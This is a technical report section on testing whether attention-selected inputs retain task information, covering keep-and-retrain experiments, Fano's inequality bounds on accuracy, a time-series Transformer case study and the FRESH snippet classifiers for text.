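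A single model trained on randomly reduced inputs can replace the fresh models otherwise trained for each selection size, and its scores then describe the model that actually does the task. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a copy of every input with at least half of its words dropped. This raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and also checks that each masked input still resembles what the model was trained on. For claim A, a fresh model still has an advantage because it can specialise in the kind of input that attention produces, while the single model must handle every random selection.

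The drawback of retraining is that the new model is a different network from the one under study. Ahern and colleagues openly accept this because they want to measure how important the dropped features are for prediction, rather than how much one trained model relies on them. In this report's terms, they test claim A instead of claim B.

### What an accuracy says about information

Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, converts the fresh model's accuracy into a minimum amount of task information. Let K be the number of possible labels and *e* the share of new inputs that the fresh model gets wrong. Then

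$$H(Y\mid X_S)\le H(e)+e\log_2(K-1)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the label that remains for somebody who knows the extracted signal. H(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*:

$$H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a variable that records whether the prediction is wrong. Someone who knows only the fresh model's prediction needs at most H(e) bits on average to find out whether it is wrong. If it is right, they need no more information to know the correct label. If it is wrong, which happens with probability *e*, they need at most log₂(K−1) more bits to choose among the K−1 remaining labels. The average uncertainty about the label after seeing the prediction is therefore at most H(e) + *e* log₂(K−1) bits. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) adds that a prediction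 cannot carry more information about the label than the data from which the model computed it, so the extracted signal leaves no more uncertainty than the prediction does.

Task information is the uncertainty before seeing the signal minus the uncertainty after it, so

$$I(X_S;Y)\ge H(Y)-H(e)-e\log_2(K-1)$$

With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit and the last term vanishes. An accuracy of 90% then implies at least 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. Other accuracies on the same kind of task give these minimums:

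| Accuracy of the fresh model | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information, at least (bits) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The minimum information is far from linear in accuracy. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds less than a tenth of a bit to the minimum, and even 99% accuracy guarantees only 0.92 bits (*Intelligence, physics and information*, 2020).

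The calculation depends on class balance. If 90% of the inputs have the same label, H(Y) is only 0.47 bits, and an accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee that the elements contain any information about the label. The calculation also depends on *e* over all new inputs, which a test set can only estimate. With 1,000 test inputs, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88%, which lowers the minimum from 0.53 to 0.47 bits.

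The kept words can carry much more information than the minimum. Suppose they settle the label in 80% of reviews and reveal nothing in the other 20%. A perfect model would label all of the first group and half of the second correctly, so its accuracy would be 90%. The words carry 0.8 bits, but the minimum calculated from that accuracy is 0.53. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that the bound from Fano's inequality may be a vast underestimate in practice, and describes a common refinement that uses the full table of predicted against correct labels. If all the errors of a 90% accurate model fall on negative reviews, that table implies at least 0.61 bits. If the errors are spread evenly over the two labels, the minimum is still 0.53.

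Nothing in this calculation gives an upper limit. A fresh model that guesses at random guarantees zero bits, and the signal may still determine the label completely, for example in an encrypted form that no network manages to learn. Less extreme failures are common. Cai and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, after a random 90% of each image had been removed. They compared three ways of adapting a network to these images:

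| Training on the reduced images | Accuracy | Task information, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining from scratch | 63.3% | 1.21 |
| Fine-tuning the original model on 20% of the training images | 42.2% | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning only its last layer on 10% of the training images | 19.1% | 0.05 |

Cai and colleagues report the accuracies, and the last column follows from Fano's inequality. All three networks received the same kind of reduced image, with the same task information. A reader who saw only the third result might have concluded that almost none of that information was left. Cai and colleagues propose the lighter methods for comparing explanation methods, where only the ranking matters, and say the third is about a hundred times faster. For claim A, the accuracy itself matters, so the lighter methods can give misleading results.

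High accuracy is therefore strong evidence for claim A, while low accuracy is only weak evidence against it.

### Controls

Even a high accuracy may say little about attention. If any tenth of a review is enough to judge it, the most attended tenth is enough too. Five controls help to tell such cases apart:

- **Full input.** A fresh model trained on everything shows what the architecture and training recipe can achieve. If it falls far short of the original model, low scores on reduced inputs may be the recipe's fault.
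- **Random selection of the same size.** This rules out the possibility that any selection would do. It is the control on which most of the methods in the image benchmark failed. The random choice should stay the same for each input throughout training, because redrawing it would let the fresh model see more of the input over time.
- **Fixed positions.** Keeping, say, the first and last words of every text requires no model at all. If this works as well as attention, the attention scores add nothing to a simple rule about where to look.
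- **Least attended elements.** If these do as well as the most attended ones, the ranking does not separate useful elements from useless ones, at least at that selection size.
- **Majority class.** Always answering with the most common label gives the accuracy that is possible without any input.

Madsen and colleagues use a stricter version of the majority-class control, in which they train a model with every word of the text masked. If the model beats the majority-class baseline, it is using information that the masking did not hide, such as the question in tasks that pair a text with a question. None of the five controls tests whether the positions of the kept elements carry information about the answer. That requires a separate test with a model that sees only the selection pattern.

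The following invented results show how the controls work together. The task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, and 60% of them are. Each figure is the average accuracy of five newly trained models, plus or minus about one percentage point.

| Elements kept | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended | 81 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Fixed positions (start and end) | 74 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
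| Random | 66 | 72 | 80 | 89 |
| Least attended | 61 | 63 | 69 | 84 |

The original model and a fresh model trained on the full input both reach 92% accuracy, 32 points above the 60% from always predicting the majority class. A model retrained on only the 10% of words that receive the most attention reaches 88%, which recovers 28 of those 32 points. By Fano's inequality, these words contain at least 0.44 bits of information about the task, compared with at least 0.57 bits for the full input. Claim A therefore largely holds at this selection size.

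Selecting words by attention beats selecting them at random by 16 points, but it beats keeping the start and end of the review by only 6. Reviewers often put their verdict in those places, so choosing words by position alone gives 10 of those 16 points. Comparing attention only with random selection would make it look more selective than it is.

The rules give similar results at 50%, because half of a review is usually enough however it is chosen. Keeping only the least attended half is the same as removing the most attended half in remove-and-retrain, so 84% is the result for both. Removing the most attended half lowers the score by 8 points, but keeping only that half doesn't lower it, so much of the task information must occur in both halves. Smaller selections show the differences between the rules more clearly. At 5%, the most attended words score 15 points higher than random words and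 7 points higher than fixed positions.

Now suppose the most attended words had reached only 73% at a selection size of 10%. That is within the margin of the 72% for random words, so the experiment would give no reason to prefer the attended words. But it would not show that they lack the task information. That conclusion would first require trying longer training, other kinds of fresh model, and other ways of turning the attention weights into scores.

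## A worked case: Transformers that classify time series

Schwenke and Atzmueller simplify time series by keeping mainly the steps to which a Transformer attends, and they use keep-and-retrain to check the result. Their 2021 paper *Show Me What You're Looking For* proposed the method to make a Transformer's view of a series easier to read. Their second paper that year, *Abstracting Local Transformer Attention for Enhancing Interpretability on Time Series Data*, compared ways of scoring the steps on four datasets, including heart recordings and household power use. Their full study covers 37 datasets, all with one measurement per time step. Unlike in the standard procedure, they turn the values into symbols, merge some steps instead of dropping them, and fill the gaps before training the fresh model.

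### From a full series to a reduced one

Schwenke, Stückemann and Atzmueller (2025) note in *Evaluating Higher-Level and Symbolic Features in Deep Learning on Time Series* that people find time series harder to read than text or images, so their method first makes the values coarser. It standardises the data, divides the range of values into three or five bins, and represents each bin by a symbol, which is a number from −1 to 1. With five bins, the symbols are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This removes small changes within a bin. A Transformer trained on these symbols then serves as the original model, and its attention matrices provide one score per time step.

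The invented series below has ten steps and five symbols. The training values range from −2 to 2, so each bin is 0.8 wide. The two thresholds are the average score divided by 0.8 and by 1.5, a pair of divisors used in the study. The average score here is 1, so the thresholds are 1.25 and 0.67.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
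| Symbol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Attention score | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Band | low | medium | medium | medium | high | low | low | low | high | low |
| Points that remain | – | – | 0.5 | – | 1 | – | – | – | −1 | – |
| Input to the fresh model | mask | mask | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | mask |

Steps 5 and 9 score above the higher threshold and stay unchanged. Steps 2 to 4 form a run in the medium band, so a single point at step 3, set to the median of their symbols, replaces them. The five low-scoring steps are removed. Linear interpolation then fills the gaps between the three remaining points. Steps before 3 and after 9 lie outside those points, so they get a mask value.

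This removes 70% of the series by the study's count, because three of ten points remain. Yet the fresh model receives seven numbers, most of them close to the original symbols. The largest error is at step 6, where the model gets 0.5 instead of 1. Neighbouring time steps tend to resemble each other, so interpolation can restore much of what the thresholds removed. Schwenke and Atzmueller had earlier tried masking the gaps instead, but interpolation always gave better results.

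The medium band also complicates claim A, that the kept elements contain enough information to solve the task. The point at step 3 summarises three steps, one of which scored well below average. A fresh model that does well on such a series has used information from more than just the highly attended steps.

### The runs and their baselines

The study used an archive with 85 suitable datasets and excluded those whose series were longer than 500 steps. It planned six runs for each remaining dataset, one for each combination of symbol count (three or five) and Transformer size (two layers of 8 heads, two layers of 16, or five layers of 6). Each run had a one-day time limit. In total, 170 runs on 37 datasets finished.

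Each run repeated all the training on five different splits of the data, called folds. In every fold, Schwenke and Atzmueller trained one Transformer on the raw values, one on the symbols and 32 on reduced series. The 32 come from combining eight ways of scoring the steps (a maximum or a sum over heads, then over layers, then within the resulting matrix) with four pairs of thresholds. Over all runs and folds, that makes 27,200 fresh models.

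Many of the original models were inaccurate. The Transformers trained on symbols averaged 62.6% accuracy, and those trained on raw values averaged 63.9%. A non-neural method based on shapelets, which are short subsequences typical of a class, averaged about 79% on the raw values of the same datasets. The data therefore contained task information that these Transformers had not learned to use. Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute the weak results mainly to a lack of fine-tuning, since they used the same few settings for every dataset.

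The symbol-trained model exceeded 75% accuracy in 38 runs, and its average accuracy in these "good" runs was 84.5%. The runs are not independent, because one dataset can supply up to six of them.

### Accuracy on the reduced series

The table shows the two extreme ways of scoring, which take either the maximum or the sum at all three stages. Most other combinations fall in between. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy relative to the symbol-trained model.

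| Thresholds | Scoring | All 170 runs: removed / lost | 38 good runs: removed / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.83 × average score | Maximum | 54% / 3.6 | 56% / 11.1 |
| | Sum | 46% / 2.6 | 48% / 7.1 |
| 1.25 and 0.67 × average score | Maximum | 80% / 4.7 | 70% / 10.2 |
| | Sum | 97% / 12.6 | 92% / 26.6 |
| 0.50 and 0.33 × highest score | Maximum | 41% / 5.8 | 58% / 16.6 |
| | Sum | 5% / 1.4 | 4% / 4.4 |
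| 0.56 × highest score, nothing dropped | Maximum | 47% / 7.0 | 64% / 17.8 |
| | Sum | 6% / 0.8 | 6% / 2.2 |

(The formula that the study prints for "data reduction" would give the share of points kept. Its discussion and its results only make sense if the figures are the share removed.)

The results look very favourable to claim A over all runs, but less so on the good runs. Over all runs, one setting removed 80% of the points in the time series with a loss of 4.7 percentage points, and another removed 97% with a loss of 12.6. On the good runs, the same settings removed less, yet the losses were 10.2 and 26.6 percentage points.

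The difference arises because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Suppose four runs each involve two equally common classes, and the original models have accuracies of 55%, 55%, 55% and 95%. If a reduction destroys all the task information, every fresh model can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The losses are then 5, 5, 5 and 45 points, and their average of 15 looks moderate even though no task information survived. In the actual study, the 132 weaker runs averaged about 56% accuracy before the reduction and lost only about 3 and 9 points in the two settings. They make up more than three quarters of the runs in the overall average.

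The good runs are the better guide, but their losses are probably somewhat too high. Runs chosen because the baseline scored well are more likely to be ones where it was lucky, so a second model trained on the same data would tend to do a little worse. The two settings that left the good runs almost untouched still lowered their scores by 4.4 and 2.2 points, so a few points of the larger losses may have nothing to do with missing information.

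Even so, a 10-point loss of accuracy is substantial. For two equally common classes, Fano's inequality guarantees at least 0.38 bits of task information at 84.5% accuracy, but only 0.18 bits at 74.3% and about 0.02 bits at 57.9%, the accuracy after the most drastic reduction. That reduction lowered the F1 score by 36.6 points, more than it lowered accuracy, which suggests that the fresh models increasingly predicted the more common classes.

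That last setting may not test highly attended steps at all. With the same summed scores, a threshold at half the highest score removed only about 5% of the points, so most steps must have scored at least half as high as the top one. Scores this even fall mostly in the medium band, between 0.67 and 1.25 times their average, where the setting reduces each long run of steps to a single median. The 97% of points removed were therefore largely merged into medians, and the few points left mostly summarize stretches with average attention.

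Merging may also explain why, with maximum scoring, the good runs lost about as much with 56% of the points removed as with 70%. The 70% setting has a wider medium band, so it condenses many steps that the 56% setting would drop. In the ten-step example, thresholds of 1.00 and 0.83 would drop step 2 and keep steps 3, 4, 5 and 9. That would leave four points instead of three, but none would reflect step 2.

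With maximum scoring, thresholds tied to the highest score removed 58% of the points in the good runs and lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the average-based pair that removed 70%. A single spike in attention, such as an attention sink, can cause this. The share removed also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points instead of 10. Schwenke and Atzmueller intend a person to tune the thresholds for each dataset, so the results from their four fixed pairs probably understate what the method can do.

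The scoring can matter as much as the thresholds. In the 2021 comparison, Schwenke and Atzmueller classified aircraft outlines into seven types. They summed over one dimension of the attention matrices, took the maximum over the other, and then took the maximum again to get one score per step. The fresh models reached 83.8% accuracy when they summed over the heads first but 58.7% when they summed over the layers first, although both versions removed a similar share of the data. With only 105 training series, one fold that failed to train could account for part of the gap.

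The selection also depends on which original model supplies the attention. In the good runs, Schwenke and Atzmueller measured the distance between attention matrices combined by taking the maximum over heads and layers. The average distance was 0.72 for the same series in models from different folds and 0.78 for different series of the same class in one model. Retraining the original model on another split therefore changed the attention to a series nearly as much as replacing the series with another of its class.

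### Agreement with the symbol-trained model

Accuracy compares outputs with the correct labels. Schwenke and Atzmueller also measured agreement, the share of inputs on which the fresh model and the symbol-trained model give the same output. On test data from the good runs, it ranged from 62% to 88%:

| Thresholds | Maximum scoring | Sum scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.83 × average score | 77% | 82% |
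| 1.25 and 0.67 × average score | 77% | 62% |
| 0.50 and 0.33 × highest score | 72% | 87% |
| 0.56 × highest score, nothing dropped | 70% | 88% |

Agreement between models was highest in the settings that removed only about 5% of the points. Two models can therefore disagree on about one series in eight even when their inputs are nearly identical, so 88% is a more realistic ceiling for agreement than 100%.

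Converting the values to symbols had about as large an effect as many of the reductions. In the good runs, the model trained on symbols agreed with the model trained on raw values on 79% of test series with five symbols and 72% with three. By that standard, 77% agreement after removing 70% of the points is fairly high.

Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the fresh models often capture some "core decision elements" of the original. They point out that agreement was only about five percentage points lower on test data than on training data, a smaller gap than for shapelet classifiers. But two models can reach the same outputs in different ways, so this is at most indirect evidence for claim B, that the original model relied on the kept steps.

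### A classifier built from attention weights

The same study includes a second method, the Global Coherence Representation, which summarises whole classes instead of simplifying single series. For each class, it builds a table of attention weights from all the training series in that class. Each entry stands for two positions and the symbols at them, for example "high at step 1, low at step 10". Whenever a series has those symbols at those positions, the method adds the attention weight between them to the entry.

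The tables can also classify new series without another neural network. Let X be a series with symbols x₁, x₂ and so on, and let P with the superscript c be the table for class c. The score of the class is

$$S^{c}(X)=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P^{c}_{ij}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\max_{u,v}P^{c}_{ij}(u,v)}$$

The numerator of a class's score is the sum of the table entries for all pairs of positions in the series. The denominator is what that sum would be if every pair of positions held the symbols with the largest entry in that class. The series goes to the class with the highest score. A simpler version reduces each table to one row per symbol, showing the steps at which that symbol receives attention in the class. People can read this version directly as a picture of a typical series.

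On the good runs, the full table lost only 4 to 5 percentage points compared with the symbol-trained Transformer. But much of this success may not come from attention. If every attention weight were the same, the entries would count how often each pair of symbols occurs in each class, and those counts alone can classify many series. A second version, which removes most of the effect of the counts by dividing each entry by the number of weights added to it, lost 12 to 16 points.

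Averaged over all 170 runs, the best version for each run beat the symbol-trained Transformer by about 6 points. Schwenke and Atzmueller observe that this tends to happen when the Transformer has trained badly. Their wording suggests that they chose the best version by its test results, which would inflate the figure.

They also built the tables from the Transformer's outputs instead of the correct labels, to approximate the model rather than the task. On the test data of the good runs, these tables agreed with the Transformer on 86% of series, and shapelet classifiers trained on the same outputs agreed with it on 85%.

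The tables did poorly on an artificial task in which each series consists of ten digits, each zero or one, and the label is the number of ones. The Transformer was right more than 98% of the time, but the tables were right only 31% of the time. When the label recorded only whether there were more than four ones, the tables reached 89%. Schwenke and Atzmueller explain that the classes in the first task are very similar and that the information is not tied to particular positions. The values at a few steps also can't determine the exact count, since any missing digit can change it.

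### Information in steps with little attention

To test whether weak attention matters, Schwenke and Atzmueller left small weights out of the tables. On the good runs, the tables scored 2.6 points below the Transformer when they included all weights. Leaving out weights below the average divided by 1.3 barely changed the loss, which was 2.5 points. Leaving out all weights below the average raised it to 5.1 points. Most of the useful information is evidently in the larger weights, but those just below average contribute something.

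They report that different series were classified correctly at different thresholds, and infer that elements with low attention can still hold important information. Choosing the best threshold for each run reduced the loss to 1.4 points. That gain is weaker evidence than the doubled loss, because picking the best of three results improves the average even when the results differ only by chance.

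### The missing comparison with random steps

Schwenke and Atzmueller cite ROAR as the basis for their validation, but they keep the top-ranked elements instead of removing them. They do this because time steps often share information, so a newly trained model could do well without the most attended steps even if those steps were informative.

The same redundancy makes it essential to compare attention with other ways of choosing steps, but neither the study nor its appendices include a control that keeps an equal number of random steps. The results therefore show how much accuracy remains after a given reduction, but not whether steps selected by attention preserve more accuracy than random ones.

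On smooth series, keeping steps at fixed intervals might work just as well as selecting them by attention. In the ten-step example, keeping every fourth step, starting with the first, leaves steps 1, 5 and 9, with the symbols 0, 1 and −1. Interpolation then gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, with step 10 still masked. This is at least as close to the original as the version selected by attention, and it needs no Transformer. The study does not include a fixed-position control either.

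In a 2023 follow-up study, *Identifying Informative Nodes in Attributed Spatial Sensor Networks*, Schwenke, Bloemheuvel and Atzmueller used the first ten seconds of earthquake recordings from 39 seismic stations to predict the strongest shaking at every station. They masked all stations with below-average attention, which left three or four on average, and retrained the model. The prediction error rose by 9% in one network of stations and fell by 13% in the other, where distant stations may have added mostly noise. Both changes are about as large as the reported spread between repetitions, so neither is clear-cut.

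The selected stations were mostly close to the epicentre, as a seismologist would expect. But after ten seconds only nearby stations have recorded the earthquake, so choosing the stations with the strongest early signal might work equally well. The published comparison includes neither this rule nor a random choice of stations. Schwenke and colleagues observe that several reductions are valid because the data are redundant, and that the one they obtain depends heavily on the trained model.

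## Text classifiers that see only the attended words

Jain and colleagues turned keep-and-retrain from a check into a way of building text classifiers. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains a new model that only ever receives a snippet of each text, and this model is the classifier that people use. Its accuracy is evidence for claim A, that the kept elements contain enough information to solve the task. Anyone who gets a prediction can also read all the text the classifier received.

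### From full text to snippet

Jain and colleagues first train BERT on full texts and use it only to score words, either by the classification token's attention or by gradients. An extractor then uses the scores to cut a snippet out of each text, and a second, independent BERT model learns the task from the snippets and the correct labels. The scores don't have to explain the first model correctly, because only the second model makes the predictions.

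The extractor uses either the top-k rule or its contiguous version. Suppose k is 3 and the text is "a dull plot saved by a truly superb cast", with attention weights of 0.25 for "dull", 0.15 for "saved", 0.12 for "truly", 0.28 for "superb", 0.08 for "cast" and at most 0.05 for each other word. The top-k rule keeps "dull", "saved" and "superb". The contiguous rule keeps "truly superb cast", the three consecutive words with the highest total weight (0.48), and leaves out the criticism.

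For datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence, Jain and colleagues set k to the average share of words marked, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For the other datasets, they used 20%. The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, over five random seeds.

| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sentiment of a sentence | Topic of a news item | Effect of a medical treatment | Sentiment of a review | Whether an answer about a passage is true |
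| Average length in words | 17 | 30 | 349 | 728 | 297 |
| Share kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Attention, top-k | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Attention, contiguous | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Gradients, top-k | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Gradients, contiguous | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Joint training, Lei (better variant) | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
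| Joint training, Bastings (better variant) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |

Attention is clearly better than gradients for scoring words on SST and AG News, but worse on MultiRC. Keeping contiguous words rather than scattered ones makes little difference to the classifier's performance.

Classifiers that see only the top attended words score one point lower than the full-text model on film reviews and nine points lower on SST. Snippet length probably explains much of the difference, since 30% of a film review is about 220 words and 20% of an SST sentence is three or four. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, measure the loss in errors instead and find that FRESH makes 90% more errors than the full-text model on SST and 20% more on the film reviews.

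The last two rows show earlier methods, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola and by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, which train the selector and the classifier together. This is difficult because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, and no gradient passes through it. Lei's method has to sample selections at random and reinforce the ones that lead to good predictions. Its top-k scores on SST ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across seeds, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Lei's method had the best single run, so FRESH's advantage on this dataset is mainly that its scores vary less across seeds.

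The comparison may also be a little unfair to the joint methods. They tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to length k at test time. The classifiers may have received shorter snippets than they had trained on.

The results include no classifier trained on random words, so they cannot show how much of the accuracy is due to attention. On Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the classifier also received the full question, and the results do not separate the question's contribution from the snippet's.

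### People in place of the classifier

Jain and colleagues included random snippets in a user study. They used 100 test texts from each of two datasets, showed each snippet to three people and took the majority answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Snippet | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by annotators | 99 | 87 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92 | 69 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87 | 65 |
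| Random, contiguous | 84 | 65 |
| Random, separate words | 65 | 58 |

On film reviews, participants answered 84% correctly from a random unbroken passage. FRESH raised this by eight points, which is not a clear difference with 100 texts. When the words were separate, it added 22 points. Participants found the contiguous FRESH snippets easier to read, slightly on film reviews (3.9 against 3.6 out of 5) and much more so on MultiRC (3.7 against 2.5).

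The MultiRC scores are not strong evidence for claim A, even though a classifier trained on FRESH's snippets scored 0.67, almost the same as the full-text model's 0.68. People answered 87% of the questions correctly from the annotators' passages but only 69% from FRESH's snippets, so the snippets probably left out much of the evidence. The full-text model was too weak for this loss to show when the two scores were compared. Matching a full-text model is good evidence that a snippet contains the task information only if that model solves the task well.

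### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call their snippets "faithful by construction" because the classifier had no other part of the text. If s is the step that cuts a snippet from a text x, and p is the classifier, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}=p(s(x))$$

The classifier sees only the snippet, so two texts with the same snippet must get the same prediction (given the same question, if there is one). This is true for every input, however complex the classifier is, and needs no experiment to confirm it. Heatmaps over a full-text model don't guarantee that texts with the same highlighted words get the same prediction.

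The guarantee means that the classifier can use only the words in the snippet, but it does not identify which of those words affected the prediction. A classifier that always answered "positive" would satisfy the guarantee with any snippet. Given 220 words from a film review, a classifier may base its prediction on three of them, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses the snippet.

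In the formula, the step s reads the whole text, so a word outside the snippet can also affect the prediction by changing which words s selects. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that mentions Iran and calls the film's length disappointing. A selector might classify the review as negative because it learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews in training, and then pass on only "disappointed". The classifier did use "disappointed", but the snippet would mislead a reader about why the system predicted a negative review.

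FRESH does not reward its first model for the classifier's success, so that model lacks one incentive to signal the label through the words it selects. But it has already learned the task from the full text before it scores any words, and the positions it selects can reveal the label on their own. Jain and colleagues say that their method cannot readily explain why it selected a particular snippet.

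Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, tested how stable such selections are. They replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, such as "writer" with "author", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. In the first model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Both models had jointly trained selectors, so the rates may not apply to FRESH. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a snippet from a selector nobody understands should not count as an explanation by default.

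Nor does the guarantee extend to the first model, or to any other that reads full texts.

### Snippet classifiers as a measure

Later studies used FRESH to compare scoring methods, reasoning that better selections should produce more accurate classifiers. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) did this with BERT on six review datasets, and also tested each classifier on datasets from other sources without retraining it. Besides plain attention, their scoring methods included scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input.

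| Training data → test data | Full text | Attention | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → SST (20% kept) | 90.1 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 |
| IMDb → IMDb (2% kept) | 91.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Yelp → Yelp (10% kept) | 96.9 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 75.4 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 69.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 |
| Yelp → IMDb | 88.6 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 66.6 |

These macro F1 scores (in percent) show how much task information a few words can hold. On IMDb, where 2% of a review is only about five words, scaled attention lost just 3.2 points. When the training and test data came from the same source, plain attention scored 2.7 to 7.7 points lower than scaled attention on all six datasets. The most attended words therefore left out usable information that another selection of the same length kept.

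Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores that need no retraining, predict a snippet classifier's performance. The rank correlations varied from −0.67 to 0.97 across 18 pairs of training and test data, and only four were statistically significant. Each correlation used only a handful of scorers, so significance was hard to reach, but the wide range is still a good reason not to substitute one kind of test for the other.

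Li, He and colleagues (2023) report the highest score in this line of work in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*. They trained the first model to resist small changes in its input and to align its attention with gradient-based scores. When DeepLift was used to choose 10% of the words from this model, a snippet classifier scored 97.1 on Yelp, compared with 96.9 for ordinary BERT on the full text. When the same model's attention was used to choose the words, the score was 87.1, below the 90.4 obtained with ordinary BERT's attention.

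The advantage on Yelp did not carry over to other data. The DeepLift classifier scored 69.9 on SST and 79.1 on IMDb, compared with 86.8 and 88.6 for ordinary BERT on full texts. Snippet length may explain part of the loss, since the classifier trained on snippets of roughly 15 words but received only three or four words from each SST sentence. The selector may also favour words that are useful only for the kind of review it was trained on. In examples from Chrysostomou and Aletras, a model trained on grocery reviews highlighted "delicious", while models trained on reviews of music products highlighted "good" and "would recommend" in the same sentence.

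### How a snippet can beat the full text

Cutting words cannot add task information, so a snippet classifier can outscore the full-text model only by chance or because the full-text model failed to use some of the information in the text. Chance is a serious possibility for the Yelp result. The unrounded score is 97.05, a lead of about 0.15 points, or some 60 of the 38,000 test reviews, and it comes from the best of five scorers.

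Some gains are larger. With scaled attention from Li and colleagues' model, a classifier trained on SST snippets scored 90.2 on Yelp and 86.3 on IMDb, compared with 87.9 and 84.3 for ordinary BERT on full texts.

One likely cause is that a shorter input contains fewer accidental patterns. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and a word unrelated to sentiment occurs in three training reviews. The chance that all three have the same label is one in four, so among 4,000 such words, about 1,000 would look like perfect indicators of sentiment. A full-text classifier may learn some of them and make errors on new reviews. If the scorer ranks them below words like "superb", the snippet classifier never receives them. Removing them could also help on a new kind of review, if the remaining words mean the same there.

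Irrelevant words can also interfere with relevant ones at test time. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared models' confidence in the correct label when given the full text and when given only the words annotators had marked. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, was generally more confident with the marked words alone, whereas BERT was less confident. Kamp and colleagues did not retrain the models on the shortened texts, so unfamiliar input could account for part of the difference. Still, the contrast between the two models suggests that the benefit of cutting words depends on the classifier.

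A snippet may also carry information about the first model's prediction. If that model classifies a mixed review as positive and scores the words accordingly, the snippet will contain mostly praise. The second classifier's prediction then depends partly on the first model's, although its own training can help it correct the first model's mistakes.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The FRESH scores above date from 2020 to 2023, and all come from BERT or close relatives of similar size. Researchers still train classifiers on extracted words, but recent work often returns to joint training. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a selector and a classifier that share one measure of error. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) keep about 10% of each IMDb review and use a large selector-classifier pair to train a smaller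 one, which significantly improves the small pair's accuracy. Like Jain and colleagues, they call the design faithful because the classifier uses only the selected words.

With joint training, the selector learns to pick whatever words help its classifier. For claim A, high accuracy therefore shows that some tenth of the words is enough, but it doesn't test the words an existing model attends to.

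Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, drop the restriction to snippets. They point out that classifiers restricted this way are often less accurate than ordinary ones, and that the selector may be what determines the class. They train a single model to classify the full text and, in the same pass, mark the words that support each class. To train the marks, they give the model one version of the text that keeps the marked words and another that removes them, but they do not train it to classify either version better. This prevents the marks from determining the decision. However, the method loses the upper bound that FRESH provides and brings back distribution shift.

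## Keeping the attended elements and removing them answer different questions

Keep-and-retrain trains a new model on the elements that attention selects, while remove-and-retrain (ROAR) trains one on everything else. Neither test can replace the other, even though Sarpong and Commey call keep-and-retrain the dual of ROAR, because an element can pass one and fail the other. On photographs, the scoring methods that do best in one test often do worst in the other.

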